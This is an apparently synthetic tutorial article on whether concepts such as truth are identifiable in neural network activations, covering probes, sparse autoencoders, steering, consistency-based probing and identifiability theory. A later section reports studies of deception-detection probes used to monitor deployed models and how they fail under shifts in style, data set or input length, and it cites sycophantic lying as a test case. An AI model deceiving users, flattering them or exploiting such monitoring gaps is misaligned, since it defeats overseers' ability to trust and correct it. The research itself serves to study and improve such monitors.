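# Identifiability of concepts in neural network representations: stating the assumptions and testing them

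## What does it mean to identify a concept inside a neural network?

Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers on the way from input to output, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its millions or billions of weights, until the outputs are good, and any meaning the intermediate numbers acquire is a by-product. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out that meaning. Many of its results are claims that some pattern in the numbers represents a concept a person would recognise, such as a sentence's tense or sentiment.

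Identifiability is a standard for judging claims to have found a concept in a neural network. A concept is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out every other interpretation except harmless relabellings. The term comes from statistics and econometrics, and much of the difficulty in applying it to networks is specifying which relabellings are harmless.

### One model and one concept

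A researcher looking for the concept "this statement is true" in a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, might give the model "Paris is the capital of France" and then "Paris is the capital of Italy". At a given layer, the model computes a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers for each statement, called the activation. The representation is the function that maps any statement to its activation at that layer. Researchers also use the word "representation" when they re-express these vectors in other coordinates. A feature is a direction, a subspace or a learned coordinate of the representation that someone proposes as encoding a concept.

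One way to propose a truth feature is to fit a probe, a small, usually linear classifier. The researcher collects statements with known truth values, records the activation a for each, and looks for weights w and an offset b such that w·a + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and the researcher then searches the dictionary for an entry that is active on true statements. Steering changes the activations instead of analyzing them. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation while the model is running, so that a becomes a + αv, and checks whether the output changes, for instance whether the model now labels a false statement "true".

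Suppose the probe correctly classifies 95 per cent of new statements as true or false. It may be detecting truth, or something that happened to accompany truth in the sample. The score is consistent with both, and the vocabulary of identifiability is a way to state exactly what remains undetermined.

### From parameters to representations

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of identifiability from Casella and Berger's standard statistics textbook. A parameter θ is identifiable if distinct values θ ≠ θ′ always give distinct distributions of the data, f(x | θ) and f(x | θ′). In the model y = (p + q)x plus noise, for example, the pair p = 1, q = 2 gives the same distribution as the pair p = 0, q = 3, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them. The sum p + q is identifiable, but p and q individually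 are not.

The toy model also illustrates two recurring terms from the theory. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the research question, such as p or p + q. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart, here all pairs that add up to 3. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an estimand identifiable if it is constant within each equivalence class and varies between classes, so p + q is identifiable in the toy model but p is not. They stress that the classes depend on what the investigator is able to do. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, are in the same class for someone who can only look at them and weigh them, but in different classes for someone who also has a magnet.

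For a neural network, the textbook definition fails if θ means the weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. Theorists therefore ask about representations instead. They treat concepts as latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly, and suppose that an unknown process g generated the data x from such variables z, so that x = g(z). *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) compares g to a renderer, which takes an object class, a colour and a position and returns a picture. In the running example, z would include whether the statement is true, how positive its wording is and what it is about, and g would turn these into a sentence.

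If f is the network's representation, f∘g maps the latent variables to the activations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines f as identifying the latent variables up to a class of transformations G if f∘g = h for some h in G. "Up to" means that the evidence determines everything except which member of G maps the latent variables to the learned coordinates. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of colour, which can be described by red, green and blue values or by hue, saturation and brightness without changing the picture. How small G can be depends on what one assumes about g and the distribution of z, since data alone cannot single out the latent variables.

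The definition requires as many learned coordinates as latent variables, but networks usually have far more coordinates than we have concepts. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues therefore extend it to require only that some subset of the coordinates recover some subset of the latent variables up to G, ignoring the remaining coordinates.

The list of latent variables may itself be partly a choice, which is a harder problem. The same paper describes an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation with a coordinate for each of the four is correct, and so is one with coordinates for temperature and current alone. The representation gives no basis for choosing between these levels of description. There may well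 be a similar choice between "true", "consistent with the encyclopaedia" and "what an expert would assert", so researchers who claim to have found the truth feature have to say which of these they mean.

### How much ambiguity remains

The classes of transformation range from very permissive to very strict. Stricter classes give stronger identification but generally require stronger assumptions. The table applies four of these classes to two latent variables, a degree of truth t and a sentiment s.

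| Transformation left open | What (t, s) might come back as | What an interpreter may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | t and s wound around each other in a spiral | The activations retain the information about truth |
| Invertible linear map | (t + s, s) | A linear probe can read truth |
| Rotation | ((t + s)/√2, (s − t)/√2) | A linear probe can read truth, and distances and angles are meaningful |
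| Reordering with rescaling | (−3s, 2t) | One single coordinate carries truth |

The claim in the first row is nearly trivial, because in these models the raw text is itself an invertible function of the latent variables and would pass the same test without a network. The claim also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. For example, if true statements lie on the right half of a plane and false ones on the left, rotating every point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre turns the two halves into interlocking spirals. This operation is invertible, so it loses no information, but no straight line separates the spirals.

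Invertible linear maps rule this out. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) settles on this class because it preserves the property most users of a representation want, the ability to separate categories with a flat boundary. If such a boundary exists in one representation, it exists in every invertible linear re-mixing of it, with the weights adjusted to match. In the table's example, a probe with weights (1, −1) reads truth perfectly, because (t + s) − s = t, even though the first coordinate is a blend.

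Steering along the weights of a perfectly accurate probe can change more than the concept it reads. Suppose the researcher steers along those probe weights, adding 1 to the first coordinate and subtracting 1 from the second. Truth is the first coordinate minus the second, so it rises by 2. Sentiment is the second coordinate, so it falls by 1. The direction that changes truth alone is (1, 0), which probe accuracy does not reveal. Angles between concept directions also depend on the coordinates. The directions for truth and sentiment are 90 degrees apart in the original coordinates but 45 degrees apart in the new ones, so an interpreter who knows a representation only up to a linear map cannot justifiably report that two concepts are orthogonal.

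Rotations preserve lengths and angles. (Nelson and colleagues work with "rigid" transformations, which also include reflections and shifts of the origin.) If only a rotation is left undetermined, the reported orthogonality still holds, and the weights used to read truth also point along the direction that changes truth and nothing else. But we still can't say which concept an individual coordinate represents. In the third row, both coordinates mix truth and sentiment in equal parts, so someone who inspected them one by one would find two puzzling features instead of the two simple concepts.

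When a representation is identified up to reordering and rescaling, each coordinate corresponds to one latent variable rather than a mixture of several, and only the variables' order, signs and units remain unknown. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) describes identification up to reordering as the gold standard because many later uses do not depend on a variable's index. Signs are as arbitrary as order. Nelson and colleagues remark that nothing dictates whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

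The four classes are not fully nested. Linear maps contain rotations, and rotations (with reflections) contain reorderings with sign changes. If the scale of each coordinate is also free, the last class no longer fits inside the rotations, because stretching one axis changes distances and angles. Someone given (−3s, 2t) can name both coordinates but cannot tell whether two statements are closer in truth than in sentiment.

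Two other classes are common. In the first, each coordinate is an invertible but possibly nonlinear function of a single latent variable t, such as t³. Once the sign is settled, the interpreter can still rank statements by truth, but cannot treat equal steps in the coordinate as equal steps in the concept. In the second, only blocks of latent variables can be recovered. For example, if two coordinates mix truth and the speaker's confidence but depend on no other variable, then truth and confidence are identified as a pair but not separately. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) treats such a block as a causal module, so one can reason about intervening on the whole block but not on truth alone.

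Which class is good enough depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two categories requires identification only up to a linear map plus a shift, steering requires identifying blocks of coordinates, and editing a model's knowledge requires identifying individual coordinates. They say it is still an open question how weak the class can be in practice for steering or editing.

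### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

The definitions so far compare a representation with the latent variables, but much of the literature compares representations with one another. Until recently, "identifiability" referred to both. Nelson and colleagues separate them. Statistical identifiability holds if independent trainings of a model give the same representation up to a simple transformation. For any two solutions θ and θ′ that minimise the expected loss, f_θ and h∘f_θ′ must differ by at most some tolerance ε for some transformation h in the allowed class. Structural identifiability holds if every solution matches the latent variables u that generated the data, meaning that h∘f_θ is within ε of u for some allowed h. Reizinger and colleagues make a closely related distinction between "relative" identifiability, from model to model, and "absolute" identifiability,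 from model to ground truth.

When matches are exact, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if every training run recovers u up to a rotation, then any two runs differ by a rotation. The converse fails, as ordinary regression shows. Nelson and colleagues use the case of a straight line fitted to data from a curved relationship. For a numerical version, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let y = x² plus noise. With enough data, least squares returns the line y = x − 1/6 every time. This fit is unique but wrong at almost every x, and repeating it does not reveal the error. The procedure identifies the straight line nearest to the curve, which is a fact about the data, but not the one the analyst wanted.

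The same thing can happen to the concept of truth. Suppose the statements people repeat most in a training corpus are nearly always true, and a very small model with a single coordinate learns to track how often people assert a statement. Across five training runs from different starting points, the coordinate is identical up to scale. People repeat both "Paris is the capital of France", which is true, and "bats are blind", which is false, so suppose both receive the same value. No transformation of that value can then distinguish the two statements. Truth is therefore not structurally identified under any of the classes in the table, even though statistical identifiability holds perfectly. The example is invented, and a real network has thousands of coordinates in which truth might also be present. But a probe reduces them to one number, and five probes fitted on the same lopsided sample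 could agree with one another without identifying truth.

Statistical and structural identifiability require different evidence. A researcher can measure statistical identifiability with two trained copies of a model and no labels. Testing structural identifiability requires the values of the latent variables, at least for a sample, and for most concepts of interest in a language model those values are only partly known or disputed. Agreement between models can't replace the missing labels. It rules out the possibility that a feature is an accident of a particular training run, but shared data and a shared objective can produce agreement just as readily when the models haven't learned the concept.

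### Three kinds of causal question

Identifiability is always relative to an estimand, the quantity to be estimated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues divide estimands in interpretability into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. An associational question is about which things occur together, such as whether activations at a layer predict whether a statement is true. A probe answers this. An interventional question is about the effect of a change, such as whether shifting the activations along the proposed truth direction makes the model label more statements "true", on average over a set of prompts. Steering answers this. A counterfactual question is about a single case. If the model has just labelled "the Nile is in Africa" as false, would it have labelled that same statement true had the activation been different and everything else relevant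 stayed the same? Answering this requires specifying what "everything else" covers, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Evidence of one kind does not by itself settle a question higher in the hierarchy. For example, a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses the direction, because some earlier computation might influence both the activations at this layer and the model's answer.

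### A score for recovery

When the true values of the concepts are available, researchers most often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well a set of learned features recovers them. To compute it, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, find for each concept the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it, then average these correlations over the concepts. They choose the features on training data and measure the correlations on separate test data. They split a concept with several values, such as positive, neutral and negative sentiment, into one yes-or-no variable per value.

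A tiny case shows the arithmetic. There are two concepts and two features, with these correlations:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sentiment | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The best feature for truth is feature 1, at 0.9, and the best for sentiment is feature 2, at 0.7. The MCC is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

Other researchers, including Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, add the condition that no two concepts may share a feature, and choose the pairing with the highest average correlation. In the tiny case, this changes nothing. But if the correlation between sentiment and feature 1 were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the two versions would give different scores. Without the condition, both concepts would be paired with feature 1 and the score would be (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, whereas with it, sentiment would be paired with feature 2 and the score would stay at 0.8. Published values are comparable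 only if the papers used the same rule.

An MCC of 1 corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, where each coordinate matches one concept up to order, sign and scale. Lower values are harder to interpret, because mixing lowers the score even when no information is missing. If truth and sentiment are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees, as in the third row, gives coordinates that each correlate with each concept at 1/√2 in absolute value. The MCC is then about 0.71, although a linear probe would still recover both concepts exactly. The MCC can also overstate how well the coordinates separate the concepts, for example when the concepts are correlated with one another.

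## Why does high accuracy not show which concept a probe has found?

The MCC requires known values for every concept under study. Most probing studies have labels for only one concept. They report how often the probe reproduces those labels on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used for training. A second, unlabelled concept may fit those labels just as well.

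### Two concepts that always agree

Suppose a model's activation for a statement consists of two numbers, c1 and c2, each either +1 or −1. The first is +1 if the statement is true, and the second is +1 if most people believe it. "Paris is the capital of France" gives (1, 1) and "Paris is the capital of Italy" gives (−1, −1). "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, so it gives (−1, 1). "Bananas are berries" is true in botany but most people don't believe it, so it gives (1, −1). A probe computes the weighted sum w1c1 + w2c2 and answers "true" if it is positive.

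If the training set contains only statements on which truth and belief agree, then c2 = c1 and the sum is (w1 + w2)c1. Every probe with w1 + w2 > 0 therefore scores 100 per cent in training and on any held-out sample from the same source. On statements where truth and belief disagree, c2 = −c1 and the sum is (w1 − w2)c1, so the probe is always right if w1 > w2 and always wrong if w1 < w2.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Accuracy where truth and belief agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
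|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 2) | 100% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |

A larger training set of the same kind would not help, because each new statement imposes the same constraint, that w1 + w2 is positive. Perfect scores in both columns do not determine the weights either, since the probe with weights (2, 1) gets perfect scores with a third of its total weight on belief.

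### Concepts that agree most of the time

Truth and belief rarely agree without exception. Suppose that they agree in 95 per cent of the training cases, that the activations also contain some noise, so a probe can be right on part of a group of cases and wrong on the rest, and that the probe scores 97 per cent. Write A for its accuracy where truth and belief agree and D for its accuracy where they disagree. Then

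0.95A + 0.05D = 0.97.

Neither A nor D can exceed 1, so D is at least 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 (when A = 1), and A is at least 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968 (when D = 1). On new data where truth and belief agree half the time, accuracy is (A + D)/2, so it lies between 70 and 98.4 per cent. The same calculation works for other mixtures.

| Share of new cases where truth and belief agree | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
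|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 75% | 85% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 70% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 55% | 99.2% |
| 0% | 40% | 100% |

A probe that reads only belief would score 95 per cent here, so the baseline for the score of 97 per cent is 95 per cent rather than chance. For a score s above the agreement rate p, the lowest possible accuracy on the disagreements, D, is (s − p)/(1 − p). A score of 99 per cent would guarantee a D of at least 80 per cent, but a score of 95 per cent would guarantee nothing about D. In practice the researcher seldom knows p, because the rival concept has no labels, and there may be many rivals.

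Even these bounds depend on A and D staying the same on the new data. For example, the disagreements in the training set might all be misconceptions about animals, while those in the new data are about medicine. If the probe performs differently on the two, its new accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Researchers can address this directly by labelling the rival concept too and testing the probe on all four combinations of truth and belief. The later section on tests of identifying assumptions covers this design.

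### How training picks one of many equally good probes

Researchers usually fit a probe by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the training error. When truth and belief always agree, every example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 1). Training then raises w1 + w2 and leaves w1 − w2 at its initial value. If the initial weights are random, two researchers with the same code and data could obtain probes with identical held-out scores, even though one scores 100 per cent and the other 0 per cent on examples where truth and belief disagree.

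A penalty on large weights makes the result reproducible, but it makes the probe rely more on whichever concept the network codes more strongly. Suppose the network codes belief three times as strongly as truth, so that the activation is (c1, 3c2). The smallest weights that fit the training data are then proportional to (1, 3), and the probe's sum is proportional to c1 + 9c2. Wherever training starts, the resulting probe is wrong in every case where truth and belief disagree.

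D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained fifty copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy on the standard test was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also had 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions matched human ratings closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their ratings and the share of women in various occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

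Their genetic example is closest to a linear probe. Neighbouring genetic variants are often so strongly correlated that a linear model can use either one. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each correlated group. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, and their ranking there was only weakly correlated with their ranking on subjects outside that population (rank correlation 0.135). All of these models are from 2020 or earlier, but the problem comes from correlated inputs and can easily arise with language-model activations. In one 2026 experiment on truth, described below, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the training set for simple facts has 1,116 statements. One can therefore change the probe's weights in nearly 3,000 independent directions without altering its output on any training statement.

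Variation between retrained models is a warning sign, but its absence is little evidence that a probe has found the intended concept. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best predictor on the training distribution has to rely on a shortcut. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The running example can show the same failure if truth and belief agree in 95 per cent of cases, and the activation encodes belief exactly but truth with a random error in one case in ten. A probe that reads the truth coordinate scores 90 per cent on any mixture of cases. The best rule for the training distribution follows belief whenever the two coordinates conflict, so it scores 95 per cent there and 50 per cent on balanced data. Someone who selects probes by their accuracy on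 held-out data from the training distribution will therefore choose the belief probe.

### When a score carries over to new data

Accuracy does extrapolate under two conditions. Every kind of activation that occurs in the new data must also occur in the data on which the researcher measured the probe, and a given activation must go with the label "true" as often as before. The measured data then contain, in principle, the probe's rate of correct answers r(a) at every activation a that matters, and the new accuracy is the average of these rates under the new frequencies q(a):

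new accuracy = Σ q(a) · r(a).

A probe's reported accuracy is an average over different kinds of input, weighted by how often each kind appears in the test set. When the probe is used on new data, this average is certain to stay the same only if the mixture of inputs is the same or the probe is equally accurate on every kind. Otherwise the researcher has to reweight the results using the new frequencies, which requires the accuracy on each kind of input, and papers usually report only the overall average.

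The example in which truth and belief always agree violates the first condition because cases where they differ have probability zero in training. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a lack of positivity. The second condition fails if, for example, the activation encodes only whether a statement is widely believed. Widely believed statements are mostly true in an encyclopaedia and mostly false in a book of popular misconceptions, so the best answer for the same activation would be "true" in the first and "false" in the second.

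Even if nobody has checked these conditions, a high score supports the claim that the concept is decodable from that layer on the distribution tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make this distinction for refusal. If a probe predicts when a model will refuse a request, it shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. They treat transfer to other settings as a separate question. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note more generally, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that explanations which fit the same data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. They recommend comparing a probe with one fitted to a randomly initialised network, which can reveal scores that don't depend on training. But a trained network may well have learned both truth and belief, and the comparison would not show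 which of them the probe has found.

"The concept" in the modest claim means whatever the labels measure. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) includes a data set in which the "deceptive" examples are answers to factual questions under an instruction to lie. In 29 to 41 per cent of these examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway, so it may not have lied. The probe separated these cases from honest ones as well as it separated the successful lies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on the others. The probe had evidently learned to detect being told to lie, which Kumar notes could mean an intention to deceive or merely a type of prompt.

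### Replacing labels with a consistency rule

People cannot always supply correct labels, especially for questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find truth from its logical structure instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe assigns them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

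[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second is small if the probe is confident, so it rules out the empty solution p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5. The argument for CCS was that few other features in a language model would satisfy such a rule.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can minimize this loss. Suppose h is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer is h. A second theorem starts from any existing probe and reverses its answers on chosen questions by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and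 p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This leaves a corrected, symmetrical form of the loss unchanged, so for every probe there is another with the same loss and any chosen pattern of answers. "Commonly believed" can satisfy the loss as well as "true" does, since people who believe a claim tend to disbelieve its negation.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove that such probes exist as functions of the question, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To test this, they attached the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing movie reviews, then fitted CCS probes to activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, from 50 random starts. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, while a substantial number of the probes detected the inserted word with 100 per cent accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering,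 two standard methods that ignore the consistency rule, also picked up the inserted word, which suggests that all three methods follow whatever is most prominent in the activations. Logistic regression with sentiment labels still worked well, because the inserted word varied independently of sentiment and the labels could therefore exclude it. They could not exclude a rival concept that agreed with them.

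In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice before asking for the sentiment. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out another possible explanation for this result. The prompt contains one "positive" or "negative" from Alice and a second from the answer being tested, and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups the activations into clusters and normalises them before fitting the probe, to remove prominent distractions. This may well work for distractions such as the words "banana" and "shed", but it adds no reason to expect the method to find truth rather than a less prominent feature that is just as consistent.

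### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

The sign flip in the two-concept example also occurs in a real network when statements are negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones.

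A probe that tracked whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because that property matches truth in every affirmative statement and is the opposite of truth in every negated one. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips under negation and how much lies along one that does not. The flipping direction's share was about 0.38 at layer 7, compared with 0.1 for the other direction. The shares were about 0.33 each at layer 12, and the direction that does not flip had the larger share in the middle layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements in those middle layers also worked on negated ones. Scores on affirmative statements alone did not show this difference between layers.

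The middle-layer probes worked on statements that join two facts, but not on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about truth in a form that the first probe did not use. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained for the task did poorly, so choosing the wrong direction can't explain the failure there.

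Some truth probes work well on data unlike their training set. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual statements, which share hardly any vocabulary with the sums. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied probes trained on simple factual statements to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and these generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. A surface cue peculiar to one data set would be unlikely to produce either result, but another concept could if it correlates with truth in both the training and test data, as common belief might in simple facts and exam questions.

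In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five types of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changes its answer to an exam question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie because it is not what the user expects.

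The second test separates factual truth from honesty towards the user. If the prompt did not change how the model represents truth, a probe for factual truth should score near 0, because it would rank the cases in reverse, and a probe for honesty should score near 1. A score near 0.55 matches neither. The first test is harder to interpret because its labels assume that the model's assessment stayed the same as its original answer. A claim of expertise might have changed that assessment, in which case there would be no lie to detect.

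When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data sets together, it performed well on every one. Some direction therefore works for all of them, and the probes that failed to transfer from one data set to another had not found it. The test cases were new, but they came from data sets that had contributed training cases, so both conditions for extrapolation were roughly met. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran a harder test. They trained probes on all but one of seven question-answering data sets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, then tested them on the data set they had left out. Performance dropped substantially in every case. When the training mixture included all seven, performance was only slightly below that of specialised probes. The two papers use different models and labels, but their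 results are compatible, because a probe can perform well on every distribution it was trained on and still fail on a new one.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to geometry, since the weight vectors of most pairs of probes were close to perpendicular. The two-concept example shows why angles between weights can mislead. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet they give identical answers wherever truth and belief agree. Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes the data into account,

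wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where w and v are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0.9 if truth and belief agree in 95 per cent of cases and each is +1 half the time, and it is 0 if they agree in half. Across pairs of data sets it accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, against 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. The close fit is less surprising than it looks. One of the two probes was trained on the test data set and reproduces its labels almost perfectly, so agreeing with that probe is nearly the same as being accurate. The measure also requires labels from the new data set, so it explains a failure of transfer after the fact and cannot forecast one.

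### Do sparse autoencoders make probes more robust?

If the entries of an SAE's dictionary correspond to concepts, a probe built from a few relevant entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on eight of their 113 classification data sets, using deliberately shifted test sets. The shifts included translation into another language, altered spellings of names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. They selected the dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes, fitted a logistic regression to them, and compared it with a logistic regression on the raw activations. On 300 shifted examples per data set, the SAE probes often did worse.

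They considered two explanations. The first was that the probes included irrelevant entries, so they had a language model rank the entries by relevance and removed the low-ranking ones. This helped in two of the three data sets they examined, but only by 0.024 and 0.052 AUC, a small part of the loss. The second was that even the relevant entries had a narrower meaning than their names suggested. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a single dictionary entry described as responding to mentions of living rooms achieved an AUC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. In the English data, the texts that mention a living room are the same ones that contain the English words, so the entry was labelled as detecting the mention when it detected the words.

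SAEs helped expose some shortcuts. In a data set of human and machine-written text, one SAE entry separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same shortcut with ordinary logistic regression by looking at which words and symbols it responded to most. Examining what the classifier responded to exposed the shortcut, and the SAE made that step more convenient.

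### Deception probes and the choice of training data

Probes for deception could be used to monitor deployed systems, where the inputs will differ from any training set. Kumar trained such probes on Gemma 3 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, using three data sets: deliberate false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. The AUROC was at least 0.98 when a probe was tested on the same data set it was trained on, but ranged from 0.147 to 0.874 when it was tested on a different one. The lowest value came from a probe trained on false answers and tested on contradicted beliefs in the largest model. It is so far below chance that reversing the probe's output would have given 0.853, which shows that the activations did carry usable information. Retraining the probe at the layer that suited the new data set did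 not fix the poor transfer.

Probes trained on ordinary text also lost much of their accuracy when the model answered as a pirate, in slang or in formal academic prose, and those for the largest model fell to chance. Kumar then added four of eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC recovered to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest, because the training data no longer linked deception to one way of writing. This is one author's preprint on one family of models. Every example still paired deception with an instruction to deceive, so the recovery does not show whether the probes detect the deception or the instruction.

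*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also found that the prompt mattered, with the pair of instructions used to create honest and deceptive training examples accounting for 70.6 per cent of the variance in probe performance. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes with hindsight, which inflates the larger figure, although their tests on synthetic data suggest it is attainable when the type of deception is known in advance. They conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it is worried about and train a probe for that. This brings the training distribution closer to the cases the organisation cares about, so the probe relies less on extrapolation.

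Even if a probe found the right concept in its test data, it can lose accuracy in deployment because of changes in input format that have nothing to do with the concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

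## Why is data alone not enough, and which assumptions make concepts recoverable?

Labels tie a probe to a concept, though only loosely. Many methods for finding features use no labels and rely on the concepts becoming distinguishable once a network has learned to describe the data well. This can't work without further assumptions. Much of identifiability theory is about which assumptions to add and how much ambiguity each one removes.

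### Perfect reconstruction leaves every invertible map open

An autoencoder is a network with two parts. The encoder e turns an input x into a list of numbers z = e(x), and the decoder d tries to rebuild x from z. Training minimises the average of ‖x − d(e(x))‖², the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. Now take any invertible map h, apply it after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. The new encoder is h∘e, the new decoder is d∘h⁻¹, and the reconstruction is

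d(h⁻¹(h(e(x)))) = d(e(x)).

The loss is the same on every input, so no amount of data can help us choose between the two versions. For instance, h might mix a statement's truth t and sentiment s by turning (t, s) into (t + s, s), as in the first section. The new decoder subtracts the second number from the first to recover t, then applies the original decoder.

A real network cannot implement every h, but it can absorb any linear h without fitting the data any worse, by changing the weights in the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first. Researchers therefore add a condition on z, often that its coordinates are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. Independence is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), where the latent variables are called "sources". It also motivates much of the work on "disentangled" representations,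 in which each coordinate should follow one factor of variation in the data.

### Independence alone does not help

In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) consider data that an invertible function produces from independent latent variables. They prove that if the function is otherwise unrestricted, infinitely many combinations of function and independent latent variables fit the same data.

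The Darmois construction is one way to produce a false solution. For two measurements, x₁ and x₂, it replaces x₁ by its rank, the share of cases with a lower value, and x₂ by its rank among the cases with the same x₁. The second rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first is, so the two are independent.

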